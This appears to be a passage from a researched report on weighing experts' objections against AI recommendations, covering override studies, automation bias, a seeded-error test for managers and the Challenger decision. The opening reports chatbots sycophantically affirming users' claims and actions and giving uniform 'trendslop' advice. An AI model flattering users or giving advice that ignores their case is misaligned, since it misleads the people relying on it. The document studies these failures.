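A high rate of agreement doesn't prove sycophancy, since validating a correct claim is helpful (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026). A test has to include claims that the tester knows are false. Where no fact settles the matter, the tester can use other people's judgments instead. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. When humans did not affirm the user, the models still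 did so about half the time (Mountain View Voice, 2026). Even if the models had affirmed every action that humans approved of, they would have affirmed those actions only about twice as often as the rest. The study was about personal conduct, so this limit may not carry over to castings. People also may not notice when an answer is sycophantic, since participants rated sycophantic and other answers as about equally objective (Fortune, 2026).

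A company can estimate the ratio for its own chatbot by writing down, say, 50 true and 50 false claims about its suppliers and submitting them in the wording that managers normally use. If the chatbot endorses 45 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones, the ratio is 1.5.

### Advice that doesn't depend on the case

An AI's endorsement can be worthless as evidence even if the manager asks neutrally. *Meet 'trendslop,' the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a study led by Esade Business School in Barcelona. The researchers gave seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, workplace dilemmas with two possible answers, such as whether a company should use technology to automate jobs or to augment workers. They expected the answers to vary with the details, but across 15,000 simulations the models usually clustered around the same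 fashionable strategy, a tendency the researchers called "trendslop". In many cases the models kept to that strategy when the researchers reworded the prompt or asked for pros and cons.

Suppose a model recommends augmenting workers in 90% of the companies where that is the better choice and in 90% of the companies where it isn't. The recommendation is equally likely either way, so a director learns nothing about her own company from it. It may still be right if augmenting suits most companies, but she could have learned that without describing hers. A second model with the same tendency adds little. The reported results show how similar the answers were, but not how often they were wrong.

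The manager can test the chatbot's advice by telling it that the larger supplier has only one plant and asking again. If it still recommends dropping the smaller supplier, its advice doesn't depend on the second plant, and its endorsement of the original plan is no evidence that that plant can do the work.

### What happened when people overruled a score

The best field evidence on overrides comes from older scoring algorithms. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that hired for low-skilled service jobs. A test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could overrule it. Introducing the test made new workers stay about 25% longer. Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, for example, counted as an exception. Workers hired by managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher stayed for 6–7% less time.

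Some of those exceptions may not have been real overrides, because the data don't show whether green applicants turned down an offer. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom a manager passed over and then hired in a later month. Greens and yellows in this group stayed roughly 14% and 12% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The gap between greens and yellows was only 4%, and the estimate was imprecise. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no evidence that managers were giving up long service for higher productivity.

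These results suggest that many exceptions were mistakes, but they don't show what share. Hoffman and colleagues also caution that a manager's own knowledge may be more valuable in skilled work with complex tasks.

The evidence on bail decisions is even less favorable to people who override the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analyzed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. A judge may override it simply because she wants to release more people, so the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. Any remaining difference reflects how well the judge predicts who will miss court or be arrested again.

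On that comparison, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they used their discretion, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. The 90% is a share of judges, so it doesn't mean that 90% of overrides were wrong.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the others and similar political affiliations, though fewer had worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. If this holds in companies, seniority won't identify the people whose overrides improve decisions. A company would need to look at employees' track records and the information they use.

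Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, did better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide whether the county should investigate. For some time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff had seen with corrected ones.

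Cases with the highest scores were labeled "mandatory" investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with this label but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations of underestimated cases led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigations.

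The corrected score is only another prediction, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong. The figures on services offer some independent support, though they exist only for families the county investigated. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff could resist bad scores because they heard the calls themselves and could look up the correct records. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who have always worked with a score might do worse.

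The most plausible explanation for the studies' different results is what the people overriding the algorithm knew. In Allegheny County, the algorithm had wrong inputs and staff could see the right ones. The hiring test and the bail algorithm worked as designed, and many of the people who overrode them seem to have relied on impressions that predicted little. The engineer resembles the Allegheny staff when she objects that the second plant has no furnace. If she objected that the supplier's managers seemed unreliable, she would be closer to the hiring managers. A company should therefore estimate p separately for objections that identify a missing or incorrect fact and for objections that rest on overall judgment. It can then use those estimates when setting rules on who may override the AI.

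### How capable the AI is, and how evenly

The best-known experiment on professionals who accept generative AI's mistakes used GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's D3 Institute, describes the study, which *Organization Science* published in March 2026. Researchers gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group realistic tasks and let some of them use the model. On a product-innovation exercise, those with GPT-4 worked about 25% faster, and graders rated their work about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case, 84.5% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to prompting. GPT-4 had processed the numbers in the spreadsheet correctly but missed a clue in the interview notes, and many consultants followed its wrong answer.

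Those percentages come from older AI systems and can't be used to estimate how often today's models are wrong. In early 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test across many academic subjects, was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Current models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about distances in May 2026. An expert who assumes a chatbot can't handle a hard technical question will often be wrong.

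*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tests how reliably AI models answer 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built the collection starting from questions that some model had already gotten wrong. The five best models answered 96–98% correctly on a single try. When the researchers required correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

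Even 97% accuracy leaves plenty of room for disputes. If each of the twelve claims in the supplier report independently had a 97% chance of being right, the report would contain at least one error about 31% of the time. Given the gap between 97% and 86%, a quick check is to ask the chatbot the same question several times in different words. If its answers change, its endorsement of any one of them is weak evidence. Consistent answers may still be wrong, as the uniform strategic advice shows.

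More capable AI also changes how much review it takes to catch an error. Suppose the AI in the 1,000 decisions made only 10 errors while the expert still made 100, and none of the errors overlapped. They would disagree 110 times, and she would be right in 10, or 9%. Catching each AI error would take 22 hours of reviews instead of six. That would still be worthwhile if an error lost the company 40 hours, but not if it lost 10. Experts who use AI themselves will also make fewer errors, which raises p again. A company can't infer its own p from a benchmark, because a model that does well on exams can still be wrong about the furnace if nobody has written down what equipment the plant has.

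### Auditing the outcomes

To estimate p, a company needs to establish who was right in past disagreements. The judge should have had no part in the dispute and, where possible, should not know which answer came from the AI. The sample also has to include disagreements that the experts never voiced. If experts object only when they are almost certain, they might be right in 80% of recorded disputes, and the company would overestimate how often their unspoken doubts are justified. It can find those doubts by asking experts to write down their own answers to a random sample of cases before they see the AI's.

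The audit should also include cases where the AI and the expert agree, because that is where their shared errors are. In the version of the example with 30 shared errors, they agree 910 times and are both wrong in 3.3% of those cases, so a random sample of 100 would contain about three errors. If n randomly chosen cases contain no errors, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. A sample of 100 with no errors therefore still allows for an error rate of 3%, or about 27 errors among the 910 cases.

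#### Outcomes that the decision hides

Sometimes the decision prevents anyone from learning who was right. Suppose that in 100 loan applications the AI recommends refusal and the loan officer wants to lend. The bank lends to 60 applicants, and 12 default. Nobody knows what the other 40 would have done. If all 40 would have repaid, the 100 loans would have produced 12 defaults. If all 40 would have defaulted, the total would have been 52. The officer was therefore right in somewhere between 48 and 88 cases, which is too wide a range to show who was right more often.

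The bail study faced the same problem, since a defendant in jail can't miss a court date. When Angelova and colleagues tried the best and worst assumptions about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. They got a usable answer because the court assigned cases almost at random, so judges working the same shifts saw similar defendants. If one judge releases nearly everyone below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among the people she releases is close to the rate for that whole group. Where no judge was that lenient, the researchers extended the trend across judges to a release rate of 100%. A company could copy this method if it assigned cases to reviewers at random, but it would need many cases and reviewers who differ in how often they say yes.

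A lottery is simpler where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed. The bank could approve a randomly chosen fifth of the small loans on which the officer and the AI disagree. Repayments in that group would be representative of all the disputed small loans. Nobody should do this with reports of child abuse. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that it would be unethical to deliberately show staff wrong scores, which is why an accidental fault was so informative.

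In other cases, the company can check the disputed fact instead of waiting for an outcome. If it keeps both suppliers and the main plant never stops, it will never see whether the second plant could have taken over, but it can still send someone to the second plant to look for the furnace.

#### How many disputes are enough

A few disputes can't show whether the expert or the AI is more reliable. Suppose the expert wins exactly a third of them. The table gives the probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, if each side were really equally likely to be right:

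| Disputes | Expert right | Probability if both were equally reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 30% |
| 30 | 10 | 10% |
| 45 | 15 | 4% |
| 150 | 50 | less than 0.1% |

The company needs around 45 disputes to rule out, at the usual 5% threshold, that the expert and the AI are equally accurate. Cases in which both gave the same answer don't help, because they affect both scores equally. If the two disagree in 15% of decisions, as in the example, it takes about 300 decisions to get 45 disputes.

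However, to decide whether to hear an expert's objections, the company only needs to know whether p exceeds c/L, not whether she is right more often than the AI. With a two-hour review and 40 hours at stake, that threshold is 5%. An expert who was right in only 5% of disputes would have about a 4% chance of winning three or more out of 15, so three wins are already good evidence that reviews are worthwhile. When less is at stake, the company needs a more precise estimate of p. After 20 disputes with seven wins for the expert, p could plausibly be between 18% and 57%, which puts the review time per error caught at 3.5 to 11 hours. After 150 disputes with 50 wins, the range narrows to 26–41%, or roughly five to eight hours.

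Comparing two groups takes more data. A company might want to know whether objections that cite a specific fact succeed more often than objections based on overall judgment. The number of disputes it needs in each group is roughly

n = 16 × m(1 − m) / d²

where m is the average of the two success rates and d is the difference between them. This gives the company about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For success rates of 33% and 50%, it needs about 140 disputes of each kind. For 20% and 50%, about 40 are enough.

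Few departments have 140 disputes of one kind in a year, and the AI system may change before they reach that number. The log should therefore record which model and version produced each answer. Combining versions gives a larger sample, but if the newer model makes fewer errors, the older disputes will overstate how often the expert is right when disagreeing with the newer model.

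## Testing whether managers defer to AI

An expert who is usually right still changes nothing if the person deciding follows the AI anyway. Research on this question began with cockpits. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students working without one. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time, although the other instruments contradicted it. Unlike the director in the supplier dispute, however, none of these students had to choose between a machine and a colleague who disagreed with it.

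### When no employee stands between the decision-maker and the AI

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders, 2025) studied people in a position closer to the director's. About 300 managers and executives looked at Nvidia's recent share price and forecast its price a month later. Some then discussed their forecasts with peers while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone made a second forecast. On average, the peer groups lowered their forecasts by about $2 and the ChatGPT users raised theirs by about $5. The ChatGPT users also became more overconfident, and their second forecasts were worse than those of the peer groups.

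This is evidence that executives will move toward a chatbot's view, but only weak evidence of how well chatbots forecast. Everyone forecast the same stock over a single month, and whether optimism about one stock looks wise depends on what the market does next. Discussing a forecast in a group also differs from consulting a chatbot in more than the source of advice, since people in a group hear several opinions and may feel embarrassed to give an extreme one. Nobody in the experiment heard from ChatGPT and a well-informed dissenter at the same time.

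In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox* (2025), Jacqueline Lane, Léonard Boussioux and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 proposals for a health innovation competition. To separate the effect of an AI's verdict from that of its reasons, they had one group work without AI, showed a second group GPT-4's verdict on each proposal, and showed a third the verdict with written reasons. Over 3,002 decisions, evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with it than those who worked without AI, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection.

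Reading the AI's reasons made evaluators more likely to follow its verdicts but not more accurate. Both AI groups screened proposals better than the group without AI, judging by later in-depth expert reviews. But the group that read reasons did no better than the group that saw only verdicts, and it may have rejected more of the promising proposals. In the study's 2024 working paper, the reasons raised compliance by 12 points on criteria that call for personal judgment but made no significant difference on factual ones. Experts and non-experts responded similarly.

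Part of this deference was justified, because evaluators who listened to GPT-4 made better decisions, but the extra deference that the written reasons produced was not. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a similar pattern in other research and suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. The innovation study is limited because its evaluators worked quickly through many proposals, "accuracy" meant agreement with other experts, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Current chatbots can also argue back when someone questions them, whereas the written reasons in the study were fixed.

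### Weighing AI advice against human advice

Psychologists measure how far advice moves someone with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the director first thinks the supplier's second plant would need ten weeks to take over full production. She then reads an estimate of two weeks in the chatbot's report and revises hers to four. She has moved six of the eight weeks between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

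In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) used this measure in an online experiment called the City Manager Game. Sixty-nine university students played city managers and forecast things like the number of applications to a grant program. After a first forecast, they received a number labeled as coming from the city's own AI system ("enterprise AI"), an outside AI assistant ("personal AI") or a human expert, and then forecast again. The researchers had written all the advice beforehand, regardless of its label.

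They summarized the weights in two ways. The pooled figure gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the student's first forecast. The other figure averages each student's weights and then averages across students.

| Source of advice | Pooled weight (95% interval) | Average across students |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 (0.42–0.79) | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 (0.36–0.70) | 0.41 |
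| Human expert | 0.55 (0.37–0.71) | 0.44 |

The enterprise AI ranks first on one measure and last on the other, and the differences between sources are small enough to be due to chance. Each source was also paired with different forecasting tasks, in the same order for everyone, so even a large difference might have come from the tasks. The game is therefore no evidence that students preferred AI to a human expert, or the reverse. Students also never saw an AI and a human expert disagree. In the rounds with two advisers, both were AI systems, and students gave 0.37 of the weight to the enterprise AI, 0.28 to the personal AI and 0.35 to their own first forecast.

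In the game's later rounds, people who could consult an AI often didn't. Students had to type a code within a few seconds to see the personal AI's advice. They obtained it in 51% of rounds with four-character codes and 25% with ten-character codes. Over ten such rounds, 20 of the 69 students never obtained it and three always did. A company-wide average could likewise hide a few managers who ask a chatbot about everything and others who never open one.

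Liu and Sinchaisri also model an adviser who knows that the decision-maker may consult an AI and can predict the AI's answer. In their model, the adviser should exaggerate in the opposite direction. For example, the engineer believes the changeover would take eight weeks, the chatbot says two, and the director, who had also guessed eight, averages the three numbers. If the engineer reports her true belief, the director's final estimate is (8 + 8 + 2) ÷ 3 = 6 weeks. If the engineer says 14 instead, the final estimate is 8. But if the director never read the chatbot's answer, she averages her own 8 with the engineer's 14 and gets 11. When the engineer thinks there is an even chance that the director will consult the chatbot, her best report in the model is about 9.8 weeks, which makes the final estimate slightly too low if the director consults it and slightly too high if she doesn't.

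This would be poor advice for a real engineer. In the model, the director never notices the exaggeration, but if colleagues catch a real engineer inflating a number, she will have trouble winning her next dispute. The experimental support is also weak. When the enterprise AI could offset the personal AI's error in the game, the average error of final forecasts fell from 30.3 to 24.9, but the 95% interval for the change ran from a reduction of 15.4 to an increase of 4.5.

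### Supervisors who distrust AI-assisted work

If managers simply deferred to AI, an employee who used it should find them easier to persuade. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues found the opposite in a 2026 article in *The Leadership Quarterly*. They asked supervisors whether to trust an employee's report, and told them whether the employee had used AI. Supervisors trusted 68% of employees who had worked alone but only 24% of those who had used AI, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*

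The article covers six studies, which Avi Blizovsky (2026) describes in the Hebrew-language science magazine *Hayadan*. Five were economic games in which participants lost real money if they trusted the wrong person, and the first two had 392 and 601 participants. The sixth was a field study of academic supervisors who assessed real work by their graduate students. Together, the studies provide stronger evidence than a single survey. However, the supervisors in the games did not judge the quality of the work, so the employee's use of AI may have counted for more than it would with a director who could read the report.

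The two press accounts disagree about whether encouragement from employers helps. Tangermann writes that employees lose trust even where employers encourage AI. Blizovsky writes that permission alone doesn't help, but that explicit encouragement weakens the effect until it is no longer statistically significant. Blizovsky's account is probably more reliable because it is more specific and includes a chart from Bigman. Even with explicit encouragement, a smaller effect may still exist.

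Other research supports this. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, Martin Reimann and Oliver Schilke found that people trusted someone less when that person disclosed using AI, according to the University of Arizona Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*. This gives the manager in the supplier dispute a reason not to mention his chatbot. If he presents its report as his own work, the director has no reason to discount it as AI work, and the engineer may not know she is arguing against a chatbot's report.

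### The same advice under different labels

The cleanest way to test whether people prefer AI advice is to give them identical advice and change only the stated source. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) did this in four tasks for laypeople. Participants gave a first opinion, received advice labeled as human or AI, and then gave a second opinion. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid replotted those data in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) and found that people updated similarly under both labels. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. The participants were not managers, and no one's job or reputation depended on whose advice they took.

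In their own experiment, from July 2026, they asked 377 US residents to estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21. Participants then saw an AI's answer, either "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and could revise their estimates. The AI was right 76% of the time, compared with 61% for the participants' first judgments. Across about 60,000 pairs of estimates, participants hardly changed their estimates when the AI confirmed a strong opinion, and changed them most when it contradicted one.

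In the model that best fits the combined data, someone who hears "over 21" changes nothing if they already put the probability at 68% or more. Below that, their new estimate is

0.59 × first estimate + 0.41 × 68%

The AI's actual accuracy implies a different adjustment. It classified 82.5% of people who were over 21 as "over 21", and 30% of those who weren't, a ratio of 2.75. If its mistakes are unrelated to the participant's, an "over 21" answer supports multiplying the participant's initial odds by 2.75.

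| First estimate that the person is over 21 | Typical estimate after "over 21" | Estimate the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 23% |
| 50% | 57% | 73% |
| 80% | 80% | 92% |

By this calculation, participants gave the AI too much credit when it contradicted a confident opinion and too little when they were unsure or already agreed. They showed no general tendency to defer to the AI or to ignore it. Telling half of them how accurate the AI was did not change the pattern.

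The weight participants gave the AI did correlate with their beliefs about it and about themselves. A participant who thought the AI 20 percentage points more accurate than another participant did gave it about 7 points more weight, and one who was 20 points more confident in their own estimates gave it about 6 points less. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research that fits these results, in which people who consider themselves experts tend to discount even good AI advice, while novices tend to follow even bad advice. If this pattern held in the supplier dispute, the engineer would trust the chatbot too little on castings and the director would trust it too much, so each would find the other's attitude unreasonable.

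### Does it matter who asked the chatbot?

Managers may defer to AI when they consult it themselves but become suspicious when a subordinate does, perhaps because they see their own use as research and an employee's as a shortcut. That would reconcile these results. The executives in the Nvidia study typed their own questions and followed the answers, while the supervisors in the *Leadership Quarterly* games withheld their trust after learning that an employee had used AI.

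dig.watch's *Employees trust managers less when emails use AI* summarizes a study that offers some direct support for this. Employees judged their supervisors' use of AI in emails more harshly than their own, even when the AI had helped equally. Only 40% considered a manager sincere when AI had done much of the writing, compared with 83% when it had done little. But the study covered staff judging managers, and sincerity matters more in a message of congratulations than in a claim about a furnace. The employees were more forgiving of AI use in emails that conveyed facts.

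The explanation also doesn't account for some findings. Explicit encouragement in a company policy seems to remove much of the suspicion, which shouldn't happen if all that mattered were who asked. The Nvidia study and the trust games also had different participants and tasks, and the former compared ChatGPT with a group of peers, while the latter compared an employee who had a chatbot with one who didn't. Perceived expertise could also explain part of the contrast, since most executives know they can't predict a share price.

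The explanation is plausible but unproven. To test it, an experimenter would give managers the same answer from either a chatbot or a human analyst, and vary whether the manager or a subordinate had asked for it. If the explanation is right, managers should defer to the chatbot more, relative to the analyst, when they asked for the answer themselves than when a subordinate did. If the gap between chatbot and analyst is the same in both cases, it doesn't matter who asked.

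A director who receives a report that the manager openly made with a chatbot may already be skeptical, so a short objection from the engineer could be enough. If the director got the same answer from her own chatbot, the engineer has to persuade her to abandon a conclusion she now regards as partly her own.

### Surveys and office stories

Surveys suggest that senior people trust AI more than their staff do. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) gives results from Charter, which surveyed 5,002 workers, all of them AI users. Among the managers and executives, one in three said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) gives the same two-to-one ratio, but it may draw on the same survey and so may not be independent evidence.

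The answers describe what people think they do and exclude workers who don't use AI. They also compare AI with a manager's own judgment, not with a staff expert's. An executive who knows little about metallurgy could reasonably trust a chatbot over himself on heat treatment and still trust a staff engineer over both.

Press accounts from 2026 also describe bosses who overrule their staff with answers from a chatbot. These individual cases show that this happens but not how often, because nobody counted the bosses who asked a chatbot and then sided with their staff, and uneventful meetings rarely make the news. Reporters can find examples of the opposite as easily. Tangermann mentions the head of a technology recruiting company who banned AI-written internal messages, and another chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send one. These two may be as unusual as the bosses who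 overrule their staff.

### How to test your own managers

A company needs its own test to learn whether its managers defer to AI. The test takes about 20 old decisions and an hour or two of each manager's time. The organizers put known mistakes into AI output to see whether reviewers catch them, which is called a seeded-error test. As in the experiments above, they also swap source labels and record each manager's opinion before and after.

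1. Choose 20 closed cases in which the right answer is now known, such as whether a supplier could deliver or a repair would hold. Write half a page of background for each one.
2. Have a chatbot write a one-page report with a recommendation for each case. Check that ten reports are sound. In the other ten, plant one error serious enough to reverse the recommendation. The sound reports are essential, because a manager who rejects everything would catch every error and still be useless as a reviewer.
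3. Give the manager the background only. Ask for a yes-or-no answer, the probability that it is right and, where the question involves a quantity, an estimate.
4. Show the report. Tell half the managers that AI wrote it and the other half that an analyst did, and reverse the labels for the next report, so that every report appears under both labels and every manager sees both.
5. Ask the same questions again, and let the manager open source documents or call someone, as they would at work.

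Blanchard and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse three things: being skeptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it. A company should record these separately. One manager may doubt a report, have no time to check it and follow it anyway, while another may reject it without finding the error. More time for review might help the first manager but probably not the second.

To test whether it matters who asked the chatbot, the organizers can change how the report arrives. In some cases, the manager types the question into a window that displays a prepared answer. In others, an employee emails the same answer and says they used a chatbot. The City Manager Game also used prepared advice, since a live chatbot might give each manager a different answer.

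The organizers should tell managers beforehand that some reports and labels in the exercise will be false, explain each case afterwards, and keep individual results out of performance reviews. Nobody should plant errors in a report that someone might act on.

### A worked result

If twelve managers each review the 20 reports, they make 240 decisions, with 60 for each combination of label and report. Here "accepted" means the manager's final answer agreed with the report.

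| | Labeled as AI | Labeled as an analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reports accepted | 51 of 60 (85%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Flawed reports accepted | 33 of 60 (55%) | 30 of 60 (50%) |
| Managers who were right before a flawed report | 40 | 41 |
| Of those, the number it misled | 13 (33%) | 11 (27%) |

The managers accept 55% of the errors when a report is labeled as AI's work and 50% of the same errors when it is labeled as an analyst's. A company that looked only at the first figure could mistake a general problem with checking reports for deference to AI. With 60 decisions on each side, the 95% interval for the five-point difference runs from about −13 to +23 percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether the AI label makes the problem worse. Because the managers miss so many errors whoever wrote the report, a warning about chatbots would probably do little to help.

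The managers' first opinions reduce the 55% further, because 20 of the 33 flawed AI reports that managers accepted went to managers who had already given the wrong answer. Only the other 13 reports changed a manager's mind for the worse. Without the first opinions, the company would have attributed all 33 errors to the AI.

If managers had instead accepted 60% of flawed reports under the AI label and 30% under the analyst label, while accepting sound reports equally often under both, they would have been trusting AI more than was warranted. If the AI label had raised acceptance of sound and flawed reports by the same large amount, it would have made managers more likely to agree but no better at telling sound reports from flawed ones.

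A small company can probably detect only large effects. By the sample-size formula for comparing two kinds of dispute, detecting a gap like the one between 68% and 24% in the *Leadership Quarterly* study takes only about 20 decisions under each label, but detecting a gap of 15 points around an average of 50% takes about 180. The four-way comparison of who asked requires roughly twice as many decisions in each group, because it measures a difference between two differences.

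### How such a test can mislead

Half of the reports in the exercise are wrong, but the share at work should be far lower. If the sound reports in the AI column also corrected 13 managers who had first given the wrong answer, the AI helped as often as it did harm, and a company might decide that its managers would be better off without it. At the same rates, but with 1,000 reports of which 5% are flawed, the AI would correct about 206 decisions (950 × 13/60) and spoil about 11 (50 × 13/60). A manager may therefore be making the best use of a system that is right 95% of the time, even though following it will sometimes lead to a mistake.

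The high error rate also means that managers probably catch a larger share of errors in the exercise than they would at work. People start hunting for mistakes when they find one in every second report, but may stop looking after reading 50 sound reports in a row. Using fewer flawed reports makes the test more realistic, but it then needs many more reports in total to measure how often managers catch errors.

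Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, because changing a number often creates a contradiction elsewhere in the report. A chatbot's report that answers the wrong question can be wrong throughout without contradicting itself. It is therefore better to test managers with real mistakes from the company's log of past disputes.

Asking for a first opinion changes behavior too. A manager who has just written down "no" may stick to it to look consistent, or may think harder than usual because someone asked. To estimate this effect, the organizers can skip asking for a first opinion in a random third of cases and compare the final answers with those in the other cases.

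The choice of cases can hide deference. In the age-guessing experiment, people barely changed their guesses when they were confident and the AI agreed with them. Similarly, a manager who already agrees with every report will show no deference. If most of the cases are easy, the company will learn little about how experienced managers respond when AI contradicts them.

Managers may also disbelieve the labels. Many people think they recognize a chatbot's style, and a manager who doubts that an analyst wrote the report is effectively judging it as AI-written under both labels. This makes the two columns look more alike than they should. The organizers can ask managers afterwards who they think wrote each report, and rewrite any report whose author nearly everyone guesses correctly.

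Everyone in the exercise reads the report, but at work some managers never consult a chatbot. The students in the City Manager Game were willing to skip AI advice to avoid typing ten characters. To estimate how much AI affects its decisions overall, a company has to multiply the effect on managers who see AI output by the share of decisions in which they see it. If AI output misleads managers in 10% of the decisions where they see it, and they see it in a quarter of all decisions, it misleads them in 2.5% of all decisions.

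The results also go out of date. The AI may improve, which makes deference more reasonable, and the managers may change too. Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers who hand their thinking to generative AI could gradually lose practical judgment, according to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). Their argument is theoretical, but a company can check it by repeating the test every year. If the opinions managers give before seeing any AI output become less accurate on cases of similar difficulty, the managers are losing the judgment they need to recognize when the engineer is right.

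## Deciding what an AI-backed conclusion must come with

An organization can decide in advance what a proposer must supply before an expert has to respond, and what happens to a conclusion submitted without it. Without a rule, the people in the meeting decide who has the burden of proof, often without noticing. The clearest example is a 1986 decision that did not involve AI.

### The night before the Challenger launch

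On January 27, 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F for the space shuttle Challenger's launch the next morning. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the rocket joints. In a conference call that evening, the company advised NASA not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F, the O-ring temperature on the coldest previous launch.

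George Hardy of NASA said the recommendation not to launch appalled him. Others on the call asked the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly to put numbers on his concern, and he couldn't. He had seen much more soot behind the seals after the coldest launch, but soot had also got past them on a launch at 75°F, and he had been trying since October to get better test data. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, overruled their engineers and approved the launch. Challenger broke apart shortly after liftoff, and all seven crew members died.

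Contractors normally had to certify in writing that their equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the meeting reversed this, so that the engineers had to prove that launching was unsafe. Bob Lund, the Thiokol vice president who changed his vote, agreed, but said he realized it only days later. Nobody had announced a new rule. Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, so the company could have stopped the launch by repeating that advice.

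The engineers could not have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Brian Russell, a program manager at Thiokol, says in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger* that the engineers could show only that the risk had gone up. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, testified that he always questioned his contractors' reasoning to make sure it was sound. Asking those questions was sensible, but the shuttle should have stayed on the ground when nobody could answer them.

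How much doubt should be enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the claim behind a plan is false, F the loss from acting on a false claim, and H the loss from holding back when the claim is true. Acting is the better choice only when

qF < (1 − q)H, or q < H/(H + F)

If losing a shuttle is a thousand times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, NASA should launch only when the chance of disaster is below about 0.1%. In that case, the engineers needed to show only that the risk was above 0.1%, not that the joints would fail. In the supplier dispute, if wrongly dropping the smaller supplier would be nine times as bad as wrongly keeping it, a 10% chance that claim seven is false is enough reason to wait.

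The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to risk the more expensive mistake, and that isn't always the person proposing a change. If the chatbot's report had included a warning that a batch of castings might crack, anyone who wanted to keep shipping them should have had to show that they were sound.

### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

In February 2025 President Trump gave US agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs had about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit that Elon Musk then ran, wrote an AI script to sort them. He had no background in health care or government, and he finished the first version on his second day. The news organization ProPublica, which obtained the code, reported that the script flagged more than 2,000 contracts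 as "munchable", meaning the department could do without them.

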